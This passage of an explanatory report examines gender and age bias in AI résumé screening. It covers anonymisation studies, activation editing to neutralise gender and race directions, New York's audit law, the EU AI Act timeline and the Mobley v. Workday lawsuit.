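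Removing more of the gendered language might not help women. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs. Anonymising has backfired with human employers too. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) describes a randomised trial by France's public employment service in which participating firms became less likely to interview minority candidates when names were hidden. The researchers think that recruiters who knew a candidate's background had made allowances for weak points such as a gap in employment, and that anonymity prevented this. The firms had also volunteered, so they may already have been fairer than average.

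None of these studies tested whether anonymising hides age. Leininger and colleagues gave every applicant the age of 40 and chose first names that were common among people born in 1985. A first name can suggest a decade of birth as well as a gender. Graduation dates, the number of past jobs and old software skills also reveal age. Even if the date of birth is deleted, a recruiter needs to know how much experience an applicant has, and someone with thirty years of experience must be older than 35.

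### Editing a model's internal calculations

Karvonen and Marks tried a correction that works on the model's reading of a résumé, not on the text. They found directions in the model's activations that correspond to race and gender, then edited the activations while the model ran. In simplified form, the edit is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u} + m\,\mathbf{u}$$

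Here **h** is the activations, **u** is the gender direction with a length of 1, and *m* is the average position of the two groups along it. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied the first subtraction to word embeddings. The last term puts every applicant at the same middle position, so the model receives a normal value that doesn't distinguish women from men.

The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to under one percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all of them, while largely preserving the models' general performance. It also worked in the realistic settings where instructions had failed.

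As Gonen and Goldberg's criticism suggests, information about gender may well remain elsewhere in the activations, where a suitable classifier could find it. But Karvonen and Marks measured the gap in the models' decisions, which is what matters to an applicant, and it nearly disappeared. The remaining information could still affect a task they did not test.

The method requires access to the model's internal calculations. Employers can get that access with an open-weight model, but only the developer could edit GPT-4o or Claude this way.

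Karvonen and Marks did not edit age, which would be harder to isolate because a model's representation of age probably overlaps with its representation of experience. Fuentes and Mueller found that pushing a model's activations away from expertise sharply reduced the number of candidates it accepted, so removing age could also remove some information about an older applicant's qualifications. Editing age and gender separately might also miss a penalty that applies only to older women, if the model represents that combination in a separate direction. An audit that varies both age and gender would show whether that penalty remained after the edits.

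### Audit laws and the Workday case

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects each group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

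Auditors must calculate the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law requires no figures for age. In the records that *Applied and Filtered* examined, women's shortlisting rate at ages 46 to 55 was 78% of men's. That is below the four-fifths level that US regulators conventionally treat as a warning sign, but a New York audit would merge this age group with the others. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

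For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found only 18 audit reports. Some of the other employers may not use the tools the law covers, and the law leaves employers considerable room to decide that it does not apply to them. Penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026), but the city has rarely looked for violations. When New York State's comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025, city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

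Combining different jobs in one audit can also hide bias. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million real applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor's software. An earlier study that pooled the vendor's data had found little sign of unequal treatment. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that 25.87% of Black applicants' applications and 14.74% of Asian applicants' went to positions where the software put their group at a legally significant disadvantage. These findings concern race, but Carrasco Farré also argues that European audits should check each occupation separately, because the penalties for women and men in the PNAS study cancelled out across occupations.

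Europe's rules are broader but not yet in force for hiring tools. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, which obliges their developers to manage risks, check their data for possible discrimination and allow for human oversight. EU law bans discrimination at work by age as well as by sex, so the checks cover both. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

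In the United States, the main test of age bias in hiring software is a lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley and four other applicants over 40 say that Workday's recommendation system rejected them from hundreds of jobs, almost always without an interview. They rely partly on disparate impact, the legal principle that a practice can be discriminatory if it disadvantages a protected group without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed them to invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she saw the central issue as whether the system had a disparate impact on that group. A month earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits.

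Workday has lost several attempts to narrow the case. It argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, but the judge disagreed, HR Dive reports. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from its headquarters there, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July she refused to let the company immediately appeal her ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

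More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also says that two companies built the three features at issue, that the features learned from different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

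The Workday case may still leave older women's treatment unclear. The proposed classes allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, and US law covers sex and age in separate statutes. In *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk* (2020), a federal appeals court in Denver allowed older women who had lost their casino jobs to sue over sex and age combined. That decision does not bind the California court hearing the Workday case.
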